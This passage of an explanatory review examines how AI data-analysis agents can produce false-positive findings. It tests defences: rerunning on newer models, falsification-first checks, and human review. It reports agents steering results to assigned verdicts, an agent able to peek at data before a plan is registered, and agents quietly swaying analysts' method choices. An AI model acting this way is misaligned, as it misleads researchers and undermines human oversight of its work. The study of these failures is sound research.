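If the analysis is run on a model that did not exist when the prompt was written, nobody can have tuned the prompt on that model. This remedy works to the extent that a prompt that distorts one model's answers affects the next model differently.

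Thomas and colleagues tested models on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were machine-written, presumably none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, based on food diaries from 100 untreated people. In the full set of 9,161 diary pairs, the answer was 50%. The experiment covered 20 models from four companies and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as machine-written, or chose the second day as the one with fewer calories at least 53% of the time.

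On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) failed for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment before xAI released its Grok 4.20 model. Six of the seven hacks that worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. The 95% Wilson interval for this failure rate is 49% to 97%, which is too narrow because all seven cases involve the same two models.

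The 53% threshold for the diaries is very lenient. A model that tossed a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this threshold to detect small shifts, and they note that significance at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%.

Comparing the hacks with all the usable results shows how much carried over.

| | Share of all results that count as a hack | Share of hacks that also worked on the next model |
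|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

For the diaries, a successful hack on one model barely predicted a hack on the next. Most of these hacks were probably random variation, which any independent repetition would have exposed. For the reviews, a hack on one model roughly doubled the chance of a hack on the next, so some of the distortion seems to carry over.

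A researcher can also exploit the hacks that survive. If each has a 27% chance of working on the next model and the chances are independent, someone who registers four of them has a 72% chance that at least one works. Readers would need to see every registration, including those that failed. Thomas and colleagues tested two other strategies, registering either the most extreme combination or the one that had worked most often so far, and at least 60% of the hacks still failed.

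To measure how many true effects would be missed, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55 to 95% of pairs. When one model had detected the effect, the next model detected it again about as often as the same model did on resampled data. The intervals overlapped for every effect size, so there is no sign of a large drop in detection, though a small one is possible. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the average wait for the next qualifying model would have been 14.5 days.

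The protocol should also help with data-analysis agents whose errors come from quirks of one model. For example, opposing personas changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on immigration but did not change those of two newer models. But the new model still analyzes the same data. If a null dataset contains a strong chance correlation, the new model will find it too, and the registered plan will appear to confirm it. An agent that searched the file before its user wrote the plan could therefore pass the test even if neither model is flawed.

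### Trying to refute the result

In April 2026, Fa and Culjak proposed a falsification-first standard that would change what researchers ask agents to do. They argue that if an agent can produce an analysis with very little effort, it can also easily look for ways the conclusion might fail. Every claim that rests on existing data should therefore come with serious attempts to disprove it, such as checks for confounding, selection, measurement error and arbitrary choices of method. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to look for flaws in it. Fa and Culjak would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

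The paper's one experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't test the remedy. Two agents received data from the same American health survey. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to show that the two are unrelated.

| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
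| Find a relation | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no relation | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

Fa and Culjak give the second result per 1 nmol/L, which makes it look much closer to zero than the first. On the same scale, its interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second agent's answer is mainly less precise rather than contradictory. Both agents reached the verdict they had been told to reach, but the data are real, so nobody knows which verdict is correct.

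The second agent also shows how refutation can go wrong, because an analyst can make a true effect disappear by choosing an imprecise analysis. Suppose an effect exists and each of five independent checks would detect it 80% of the time. A claim that must pass all five survives only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. An agent that could pick its checks after seeing the results would reject true effects even more often. Balani and Panda's extremely critical instructions similarly led a model to doubt a clear effect.

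POPPER's way of combining tests is less wasteful because no single check can reject a finding on its own. By the conversion above, a test with p = 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 0.71, which strong results from other tests can offset. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as their main evidence that their approach is feasible, but it supports automated testing with an error limit, which is narrower than their proposal. They have not shown that demanding refutations would lower the false-positive rate of ordinary agents, or how many true findings it would discard.

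### Human review

A human supervisor could reject a poor analysis before it produces a false result. But in an experiment Anthropic reported in October 2026, 50 analysts worked with an agent that had been assigned a preference among methods, and 86% of their method choices followed that preference.

The 86% figure is the share of choices that matched the agent's preference. It is not an error rate, because all the options were defensible. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the preferences, so an agent in ordinary use might push less hard. The figure also includes choices that the analysts would have made anyway. With two equally attractive options, for example, half of their choices would match the preference by chance.

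The result still matters for false positives, because p-hacking also works through defensible choices. If an analysis requires five decisions and an analyst has an independent 86% chance of following the agent on each, the analyst will follow it on all five 47% of the time. The analyst may approve every step without noticing that together they favor one answer. The experts who judged the persona agents' analyses one at a time had the same difficulty.

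The Gemini reviewer in Luo and colleagues' experiment did better with a record of everything the agent tried, and other reviewers probably would too. But the Gemini reviewer also flagged many sound projects, so rejecting every flagged result would discard many true findings.
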